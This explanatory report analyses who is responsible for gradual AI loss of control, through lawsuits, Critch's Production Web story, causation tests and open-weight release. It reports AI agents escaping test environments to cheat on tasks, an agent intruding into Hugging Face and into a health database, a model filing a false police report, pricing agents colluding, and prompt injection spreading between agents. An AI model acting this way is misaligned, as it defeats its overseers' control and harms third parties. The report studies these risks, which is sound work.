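The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it counted every person who saw a misleading statement about safety, the total could be many times higher. The court orders probably matter more. OpenAI would have to change how it tests its models, and a judge could punish it if it didn't. OpenAI would then be answerable for its own testing, whereas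 nobody is answerable for antibiotic resistance as a whole.

Getting that far may be slow. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation by supplying mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

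Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. There is evidence that the other major labs had identified it too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar incidents of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

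This reply is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct, because other companies' failures do not make it safe to let a test continue after a warning, and OpenAI's agents were the ones that broke into Hugging Face. It is much stronger as a point about ownership. If all the major developers lose control of their agents from time to time, a judgment against one of them deals with only part of the problem. Even if California won everything it has asked for, no one would be in charge of the combined loss of control across all developers.

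### The suit against five developers

Four days before California filed its suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI tried to address the industry as a whole by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. The nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

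The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They want the court to declare certain practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). When that article appeared on 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

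The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs come close to treating the developers as joint owners. They call them the "Frontier AI Companies" and describe a danger that all of them are creating, so OpenAI could hardly complain of being singled out. Their examples include an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

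But suing five companies together does not by itself give them a shared duty. The judge could order each one to stop what it is doing, but that would not create a body to measure the combined effect of their models or decide how much of it is acceptable. The order would also not cover developers that are not defendants, including Z.ai.

The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves, as this law requires of any private plaintiff. This requirement is likely to cause difficulty whenever harm is spread across a whole society. Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the threat from AI, so the case may depend partly on how the four organisations spent their budgets.

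Developers could try to take on a shared duty voluntarily, but that has legal risks of its own. In September 2026, another lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within two months, the same four companies were sued both for allegedly slowing down together and for failing to stop. A government could resolve this by requiring or permitting them to coordinate, but it would then take on much of the mandate itself.

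The nonprofits list permanent loss of control among the harms they fear. According to Swenson, they mean losing control of AI systems that are broadly as smart as people and increasingly run themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different, gradual loss of control. An order against new models might slow this gradual loss by keeping AI less capable than it would otherwise become, but existing models would stay in use, and employers and governments could go on replacing people with them.

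## The argument that gradual loss of control has no single author

OpenAI ran every agent in the attack on Hugging Face. Gradual loss of control could instead result from millions of sensible decisions by firms and governments that use models from several developers. In that case, knowing who the developers are would not show that any one of them caused the outcome.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument through fiction. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many parties hold power, not just one. The main story, the Production Web, has roughly six steps:

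1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the software can run their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
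3. The most automated firms, in areas such as construction and utilities, begin trading with one another because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together with robotic factories, they form a network that needs nothing from outside. Most of them replace all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. The network sells people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Its firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.
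5. Even the firms' own boards can no longer tell whether the firms are working for people or just keeping them content.
6. People finally realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

In the Production Web story, most people are better off for much of the time, and nobody wants the ending. Critch and Russell (2023) retold it in *TASRA*, which classifies AI risks by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, they call the risk "diffusion of responsibility", and the Production Web is one of their two fictional examples. They compare this kind of harm to small amounts of lead in food. No single meal contains enough for anyone to notice, but the lead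 can slowly damage people's mental health. They credit food regulation with solving that problem, and pointed out in 2023 that the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

In the story, cheap goods also protect the firms in court. Critch writes that it would be difficult or impossible to make a case for liability or harm against them, because the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard. American courts use this standard in competition cases to decide whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, for example through higher prices. Critch applies it too broadly, because it does not govern claims for injuries or defective products. People could still sue a firm that poisoned their river. But his general point holds for the earlier steps, because someone who sues for damages normally has to show a loss, and the firms' customers have only gained so far.

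### A process that does not depend on who takes part

Critch also wrote alternative versions, which all end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract those firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to loosen theirs too or lose importance.

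Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even if someone disrupts part of it, and agent-agnostic because the outcome does not depend on which people, firms or AI systems carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

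Competitive pressure keeps the Production Web going. Firms that automate quickly take business from firms that don't, whichever jobs go first. Critch therefore offers two explanations of the ending:

- Many agents destroyed humanity together. None of them was primarily responsible, but each played a significant role.
- Competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually shut people out of control, and eventually out of existence.

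He considers the two explanations compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests making sure every agent strongly prefers not to push people aside, and the second, reducing competitive pressure and giving firms better ways to cooperate.

Who owns the threat depends on whether the blame falls on many agents or on competitive pressure. If many agents share the blame, developers are among them and could answer for their part. If competitive pressure is to blame, there is nobody to sue, but a government could try to reduce the pressure if it had authority over all the competitors. In the restaurant example, Critch points out that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Similarly, a developer that would lose its customers by holding back alone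 might accept a rule that also applied to its rivals.

One reader who admired the post thought Critch had overestimated efficiency by assuming that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. These are good reasons to expect the process to be slower and patchier than in his stories, but whether it would stop depends on how strong the pressure is.

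### Why firms and governments would keep automating

Suppose two delivery firms each charge €100 for a job that costs them €95. One of them cuts its costs to €85 by letting AI plan its routes without human approval. It can now charge €90 and still make €5 a job. The other firm would lose €5 a job at that price, so even if neither firm wants less human control, the other firm has to drop human approval too or lose the work.

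Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from routine work to decisions about investment and supply chains, and they give several reasons it would be hard to resist. Training a person takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions, but few similar rules or costs apply to AI. If people think AI will soon do a job, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes AI more attractive. Fear of falling behind other countries militarily and economically gives governments a further reason to automate.

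Reversing course may also become harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace, firms need more AI to keep up. Switching it off does more and more harm as people's livelihoods come to depend on it. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would risk defeat by one that kept it.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes systemic harms as the result of many agents' actions, rather than of a single agent or sudden event.

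But developers are more than a few contributors among millions, because they can also influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation. If a developer with a tenth of the market persuaded a legislature to drop a rule, the change would affect the other nine-tenths too. This is one of the better arguments for treating a particular developer as an author of the outcome, because it would then be responsible for what it did to the rules as well as for how much AI it sold.

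### Would AI that served its owners prevent this?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Critch's post that the Production Web could not happen if each firm's AI were aligned with its owners. He reasoned that shareholders want profits they can spend, and they need food and oxygen. An AI chief executive that served them would use the firm's resources to provide these things, and would warn the board if the whole industry was heading for disaster. In the story, the firms stop benefiting even their own shareholders, so Christiano concluded that the AI systems must have been misaligned.

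Christiano also doubted that competition was strong enough to produce this ending. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of what they have, while one investor reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The economy would have doubled about 13 times by then, and if the investor's share shrinks by 4% with each doubling, 58% of it is left. People who care about things other than growth would lose some of their share, but on these numbers the economy would have to grow enormously to drive them out.

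Critch replied with a more detailed account of what happens inside a firm. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to make more decisions alone. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement, possibly in part because of competition law. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, and Critch attributes the failure to the bargaining between firms.

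He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. Even if an AI system matches its owners' wishes almost perfectly, small errors can build up over many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano was not persuaded. He saw a textbook case of misalignment in an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while taking the firm further from what the board really wants. They disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch's AI chief executive is aligned if the word means following instructions, but not if it means serving the owners' long-term interests.

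Christiano and Critch were debating what researchers should work on, but their views also affect who should be held responsible for the harm. If Christiano is right, the AI systems are faulty products, so the companies that made them are the natural parties to blame and could prevent the harm by making better ones. If Critch is right, a developer may have supplied exactly what its customer asked for, and someone needs to be in charge of getting the competitors to agree. Even when a product is faulty, its developer would not always deserve all the blame. A board that ignored the AI's warning, as in Critch's reply, would deserve much of it.

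Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the story needs both failures and would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. This makes it harder for developers to blame everything on competition, since better AI could also have prevented the harm. But most developers would have to build better AI, because one careful company could not prevent the outcome if its rivals kept selling systems that drifted from what their owners wanted.

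Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the discussion, thought governments would step in. A few great powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers than human extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger and have every reason to stop it. Critch was less confident. In 2021, his personal guesses were a 10% or greater chance this century that competing societies would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single AI.

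Shulman's argument is convincing for a visible threat of extinction, but less so for relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while losing influence, because a booming economy could hide the problem from governments too.

### Criticism of the 2025 paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived the debate in 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen was one of its critics. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Cowen's response as assuming that people will own every AI system and therefore control it, and that the danger would have to come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz replies that many people will deliberately let their AI systems act independently because it is more efficient. He adds that the danger does not require the systems to disobey anyone, misunderstand their instructions or work together against people.

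Under Cowen's first assumption, every AI system would have an identifiable owner who could answer for what it did. But nobody would be in charge of the systems' combined effect, just as owning a well does not put anyone in charge of a shared aquifer.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether giving decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and so give people more effective control. This is a fair criticism of any argument that counts all delegation as a loss. A patient who follows a doctor's advice keeps control as long as they can still change doctors, and delegating to AI likewise becomes dangerous when people can no longer take the decisions back.

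The same critic asks why people could not respond to these problems as they emerge, whereas the risk of an AI takeover or coup might become apparent too late. Gradual change does give people more time, but antibiotic resistance has been visible for decades and governments have still responded too weakly. The extra time helps only if someone is responsible for acting and reversing course has not become too difficult by then.

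One of the paper's authors replied to the critics in the comments on a LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that people might still fail to solve their collective problems even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. The author was not certain of this. It depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, if several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might rush to make binding threats first. Christiano and Critch had disagreed about much the same question four years earlier.

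The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* also discusses a 2025 paper by Krook, which predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. The hardest part to establish is that the decline would be irrevocable. Competition can explain why people would hand over a task, but they might take it back after a bad experience, as firms sometimes do with outsourced work. To show that they could not take it back, one would have to explain why every government, electorate and large firm had lost the means or the will to change course.

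### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Two ideas from philosophy describe how harm can happen with no one clearly responsible. They are easy to confuse but lead to different conclusions about developers.

A responsibility gap can arise when nobody could foresee or control what a machine did. People normally blame the driver for a car accident, but they may blame the manufacturer if it installed the brakes badly (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025). Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this way of assigning blame fails for machines that keep learning. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame either.

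The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), on government decisions that pass through many offices. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), because large teams and several companies often build one system. Thompson still argued for holding individual officials responsible for their own contributions.

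The problem of many hands fits gradual loss of control much better. An employer that uses AI instead of hiring trainees knows what it is doing, and so does the developer that sells it the model. But nobody controls the total effect of all these decisions.

A responsibility gap gives people an excuse, but the problem of many hands mostly does not. A company that could not have predicted a machine's behaviour has a reasonable defence, while one that understood its contribution can only say that holding back would have made little difference. Even if that is true, it is a reason to make all the contributors hold back together rather than to excuse them.

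Responsibility gaps could still appear later. By the fifth step of the Production Web, the boards no longer understand their firms. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, there might be nobody to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or shut down its software. This might work for harm done by one agent, but it would do little about the combined effect of millions of agents that obeyed their owners.

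### Did any one developer cause it?

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which the defendant's act did not cause the harm if the harm would have happened anyway.

Suppose an economy uses 100 units of AI, ten developers supply 10 units each, and people begin to lose control once AI use reaches 60 units. The 60-unit threshold only illustrates how the test works, since nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be.

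Without one of the developers, the other nine would still supply 90 units, so the harm would still happen. Many of the missing developer's customers would also switch to its rivals. If the rivals picked up 95% of its business, AI use would fall only to 99.5 units. The same is true of each developer, so by the but-for test none of the ten caused the harm, even though together they supplied all of the AI.

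The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a different test for such cases in the 1980s, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any six of the ten developers supply 60 units, which is enough, but removing one of the six leaves only 50, which is too few. Each developer is therefore a necessary part of some group of six, so all ten are causes. Rivals would have replaced a missing developer, but that doesn't change the result because the test depends only on what actually happened.

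But the NESS test has the opposite problem, because it counts almost everyone as a cause. If a million firms each use an equal share of the 100 units, any 600,000 of them are enough to reach the threshold, and each firm is a necessary member of many such groups. Every customer is therefore a cause under the test, along with the ten developers. The test also doesn't determine how much more a developer should pay than a small firm that bought a chatbot. Courts have devised other substitutes for the but-for test, mainly in cases about products that harmed many people.

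A single developer can be a but-for cause if it is large enough and hard enough to replace. Suppose total AI use is 100 units. Let *s* be the number of units the developer supplies, and let *r* be the fraction of those that rivals would replace. Without the developer, AI use would be 100 − *s*(1 − *r*). The developer is a but-for cause if this is below 60, that is, if *s*(1 − *r*) is more than 40.

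| Developer's share | Share of its business that rivals replace | AI use without it | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90 | No |
| 10% | 95% | 99.5 | No |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | 55 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 75 | No |
| 90% | 50% | 55 | Yes |
| 90% | 95% | 95.5 | No |

Even a developer with 90% of the market is not a but-for cause if competitors could quickly replace nearly everything it sells. This weakens the argument that developers own the threat because there are so few of them. Market share matters less than whether customers can go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. A developer would be harder to replace if its models were far ahead of everyone else's, or if its customers had built their systems around those models.

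The result also depends on how far AI use has passed the threshold. Suppose the ten developers supply only 6.2 units each, or 62 in total. If one disappeared and nobody replaced it, AI use would fall to 55.8 units, so each developer would be a but-for cause. If rivals replaced 95% of its business, AI use would fall only to 61.69 units, and no developer would be a but-for cause. A developer might therefore be a but-for cause when the harm began but not a few years later, after the market had grown.

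Groups of developers can pass the test when individuals cannot. Without five of the ten developers, AI use would fall to 50 units if nobody replaced them, but only to 97.5 if the other five picked up 95% of the lost business. A court order against half of the industry could therefore have almost no effect on AI use, while a rule that applied to all ten developers, and to any newcomers, could keep it below 60. Chin reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that it makes sense to start with developers, because they can often prevent harm most cheaply, but argues that this is not enough when many of the risks are outside their control.

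## Who holds control after release: deployers, operators and open models

A rule covering every developer could limit AI use only if developers still controlled the models people use. Developers mostly don't control open-weight models after release. Everyone may know which company made such a model, but neither that company nor anyone else can change or stop all the copies.

### One model from training to use

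Suppose a developer trains a model and an insurer uses it to decide claims. Until release, the developer chooses the training data, tests the result and can still cancel the project, whether the model will be hosted or open-weight.

If the model is hosted, the insurer sends each claim to the developer's servers and gets back an answer. The weights, the model's trained parameters, never leave those servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists controls the developer keeps, including monitoring use, limiting requests, updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model. The insurer decides which claims the model handles and whether an employee checks the results. Either company can end the insurer's use of the model, but only the developer can shut it down for all users.

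If the model is open-weight, the insurer downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented computers. The developer then loses all of those powers over that copy. The insurer can train it further, remove its safety filters or pass it on, and the developer might never find out.

| Step | Who decides for a hosted model | Who decides for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer | Developer |
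| Release | Developer, which can reverse it later | Developer, which cannot reverse it |
| Further training | Customers, if the developer allows it | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Choice of tasks and human checks | Deployer | Deployer |
| Correcting a fault | Developer, for all users at once | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Shutting it down | Developer for everyone, deployer for itself | Each holder, for its own copy |

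*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two of OpenAI's models to illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025, an update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

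Hosting doesn't give a developer complete control either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that most commercial developers let customers train hosted models further, and that researchers have used further training to remove safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. On this view, restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness. Safeguards do fail this way, but OpenAI can still delete an altered version on its own servers, which Meta cannot do with altered copies of Llama 2.

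### Why nobody can recall a released copy

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. A copy can run without an internet connection, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely. If the developer removes the files from Hugging Face, new users may find them harder to get, but anyone who already has them can keep using them and upload them elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes release as "one-directional", because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose model Hugging Face used to investigate the cyberattack.

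Fine-tuning can also make a copy behave differently from the original. It trains a finished model on new examples, adjusting the parameters to make the desired answers more likely. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on the same parameters, so fine-tuning can weaken it, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data eroded safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models are versions that people fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

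Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of it. Leaving dangerous material, such as hazardous virology, out of the original training data lasts longer, so a developer's early choices can still influence later copies. But this does little about gradual loss of control, because a developer can hardly leave out the ordinary office skills that make a model useful to employers.

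### Open models in American products

Many American companies already rely on open-weight models from developers they have no dealings with. The Republican chairs of two US House committees spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on 20 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, companies adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

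IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of what three companies told the investigators:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
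- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba therefore has no Airbnb account to close if it objects to how Airbnb uses Qwen. Airbnb can stop using Qwen, and DoorDash's estimates suggest that a deployer can often stop using a model quickly.

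The chairs are mainly worried about Chinese influence, but the loss of control would be the same with a model from any other country. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which The Rundown AI described in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. An employer that wants to automate simpler work may well accept the lower pass rate for that price.

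### Models with no reachable owner

Cursor's users did not know that Moonshot had helped make the model they were using. Releasing a model can therefore hide who developed it, as well as end the developer's control over it. The House committee chairs warn that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

They compare this with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American phone networks kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Copies of a model are much harder to trace than radios on mobile phone masts, which inspectors could find.

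Even when investigators can trace a model, they may find nobody they can hold to account:

- The developer may be abroad. An American court can rule against a foreign company, but may struggle to enforce the ruling if the company has no property or staff in the United States.
- The developer may no longer exist. If a start-up closes, its weights remain on other people's computers, with nobody left to correct faults or pay for harm.
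- The person who changed the model may be anonymous. Someone can fine-tune a model, upload it under a false name and never return.

The number of altered versions makes this worse. *Two Loops*, a report from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen. Casper and colleagues add that a model may be modified many times in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Leibo and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents built on open-source code from contributors around the world.

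The chairs' recommendations mostly work around the lack of an owner. They want an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Both measures would apply to companies that sell or use the models in the United States, because Congress can regulate those companies more easily than it can regulate Alibaba.

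### When a modifier becomes responsible in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines explaining when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider and takes on responsibility for it.

A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, as a rough test, this is generally the case if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ computing operations when the original is a model with systemic risk,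 and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

This leaves out most fine-tuning. If the computing power for training the original model cost $30 million, a modifier would have to spend more than $10 million at the same prices to meet the one-third test. According to the House committee chairs, stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing power. At $5,000, that is one two-thousandth of the threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a cheap modification had significantly increased systemic risk, but it would first have to find the modifier.

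Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even when modifying a model makes someone a provider, their duties cover only the modification. This is fair to a small company that adapts someone else's model, and the original provider may still have duties of its own, but no single company then has to answer for the finished model as a whole.

The one-third test appears to be unchanged in late 2026, and the Commission can now enforce the rules for providers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.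 These powers make known providers more answerable in Europe, but a ban on an open-weight model would not delete copies already downloaded there.

### What deployers decide

An insurer that uses an AI model decides whether its employees still check claims, whoever trained the model. If it stops the checks, it also decides whether to retrain those employees or dismiss them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, also leave it to the organisation using an AI agent to decide which actions need human approval. They note that each approval step makes the system slower and harder to expand, so a deployer facing competitive pressure has a reason to remove it.

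Contracts that shift liability onto deployers can leave them with most of the cost of a mistake. A developer's terms might cap its liability at one year of the customer's fees. If an insurer pays €100,000 a year for a model and a fault in the model causes a €2 million loss, the insurer has to bear €1.9 million of it. The insurer might use similar terms with the brokers who sell its policies. A claimant who never agreed to any of these contracts could still try to sue the developer, but the insurer is easier to identify and sue. A company that downloads a free model may have nobody to share the cost with, since open licences commonly offer the model "as is".

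Deployers and their industry regulators are therefore arguably better owners than developers. A deployer knows what the model is for and whom it affects, and is usually in the same country as those people. A financial regulator could require human review of certain decisions whether a bank uses a hosted American model or a downloaded Chinese one. Because the bank would be responsible for complying, the regulator would not need to know who had modified the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also gives deployers a role, through legal liability for products that contain modified models.

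There is some evidence that outside pressure already affects what deployers do. Reid and colleagues talked to companies including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, and found that those facing regulatory requirements and risks to their reputation tended to give customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents. They spoke to only a selection of companies, so this doesn't establish how common such caution is or how much of it regulation causes.

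Each deployer and regulator is responsible for only part of the problem. A financial regulator can ask whether a bank treats borrowers fairly, but it has no mandate over the tax revenue lost when thousands of firms in other industries stop hiring. A government could give one body a new mandate to add up the effects across industries, as the Geneva commission does with water from different wells.

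Developers also influence what deployers choose. Reid and colleagues point out that suppliers are adding agents to everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default. Some suppliers send engineers into a customer's organisation to adapt an agent to its systems. A developer that does this has helped redesign the customer's work, so it cannot reasonably present the decision as the customer's alone.

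### Failures between agents

Some failures are beyond the reach of any one deployer. Reid and colleagues study what happens when AI agents deal with one another, and divide these situations by who makes the rules:

- One organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
- Several organisations use agents in a shared setting, such as an online marketplace, under rules they have agreed.
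- Agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet, where no central authority makes the rules.

In a shared marketplace, for example, several sellers might each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never exchange a message, and no seller asked them to collude. Something similar has already happened with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

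No seller can see this pattern from its own records, but the marketplace can compare all the prices and suspend the agents. It therefore has the information and power to act as a controller, and its rules could also give it a mandate.

On the open internet, there may be no equivalent. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who hides instructions in a popular online tool that many companies' agents use. The agents pass the instructions to other agents, and within hours the instructions have reached dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. Each company can disconnect its own agents, but no single operator can stop the spread everywhere. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to order a general shutdown.

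It may be impossible to find out whose agents are involved. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen as agents become more common. Few of the companies Reid and colleagues spoke to in mid-2026 were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and much of the evidence for the worst failures comes from experiments. The Australian study is therefore better evidence that nobody is in charge of such failures than that they already cause widespread harm.

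The study briefly mentions gradual disempowerment as outside its scope. Because it cites Kulveit and colleagues, the mention is not independent evidence for their argument. Reid and colleagues add that market forces do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies give little weight to harms such as people losing the ability to direct their own lives when they assess risks.

### What developers can still be held to

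A developer that releases weights should expect people to modify them. Tse and colleagues, including staff at Z.ai, recommend that developers fine-tune a model before release to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They also describe the staged release of GLM-5.3, a more recent model in the series that Hugging Face used. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access to a hosted version, and the weights came last. A developer can stop at any of these stages if it finds a problem, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for the decision to release. Some proposed laws would extend its liability to released weights, but liability would not restore its control over the copies.

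Tse and colleagues left loss of control and systemic risks out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible for gradual loss of control, since a hosted model can replace a clerk as well as a downloaded one can. Even if open models are no more dangerous in this way, they are harder to withdraw if the danger turns out to be real.

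The other argument for treating developers as owners is that they still host much of the AI that people use. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, many of them through hosted services such as ChatGPT. Nobody has a reliable figure for how total use divides between hosted and downloaded models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes adoption as inherently hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) includes an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. This differs from the share of open-weight models, because people also use Chinese models on their developers' servers and the figure leaves out open models from other countries.

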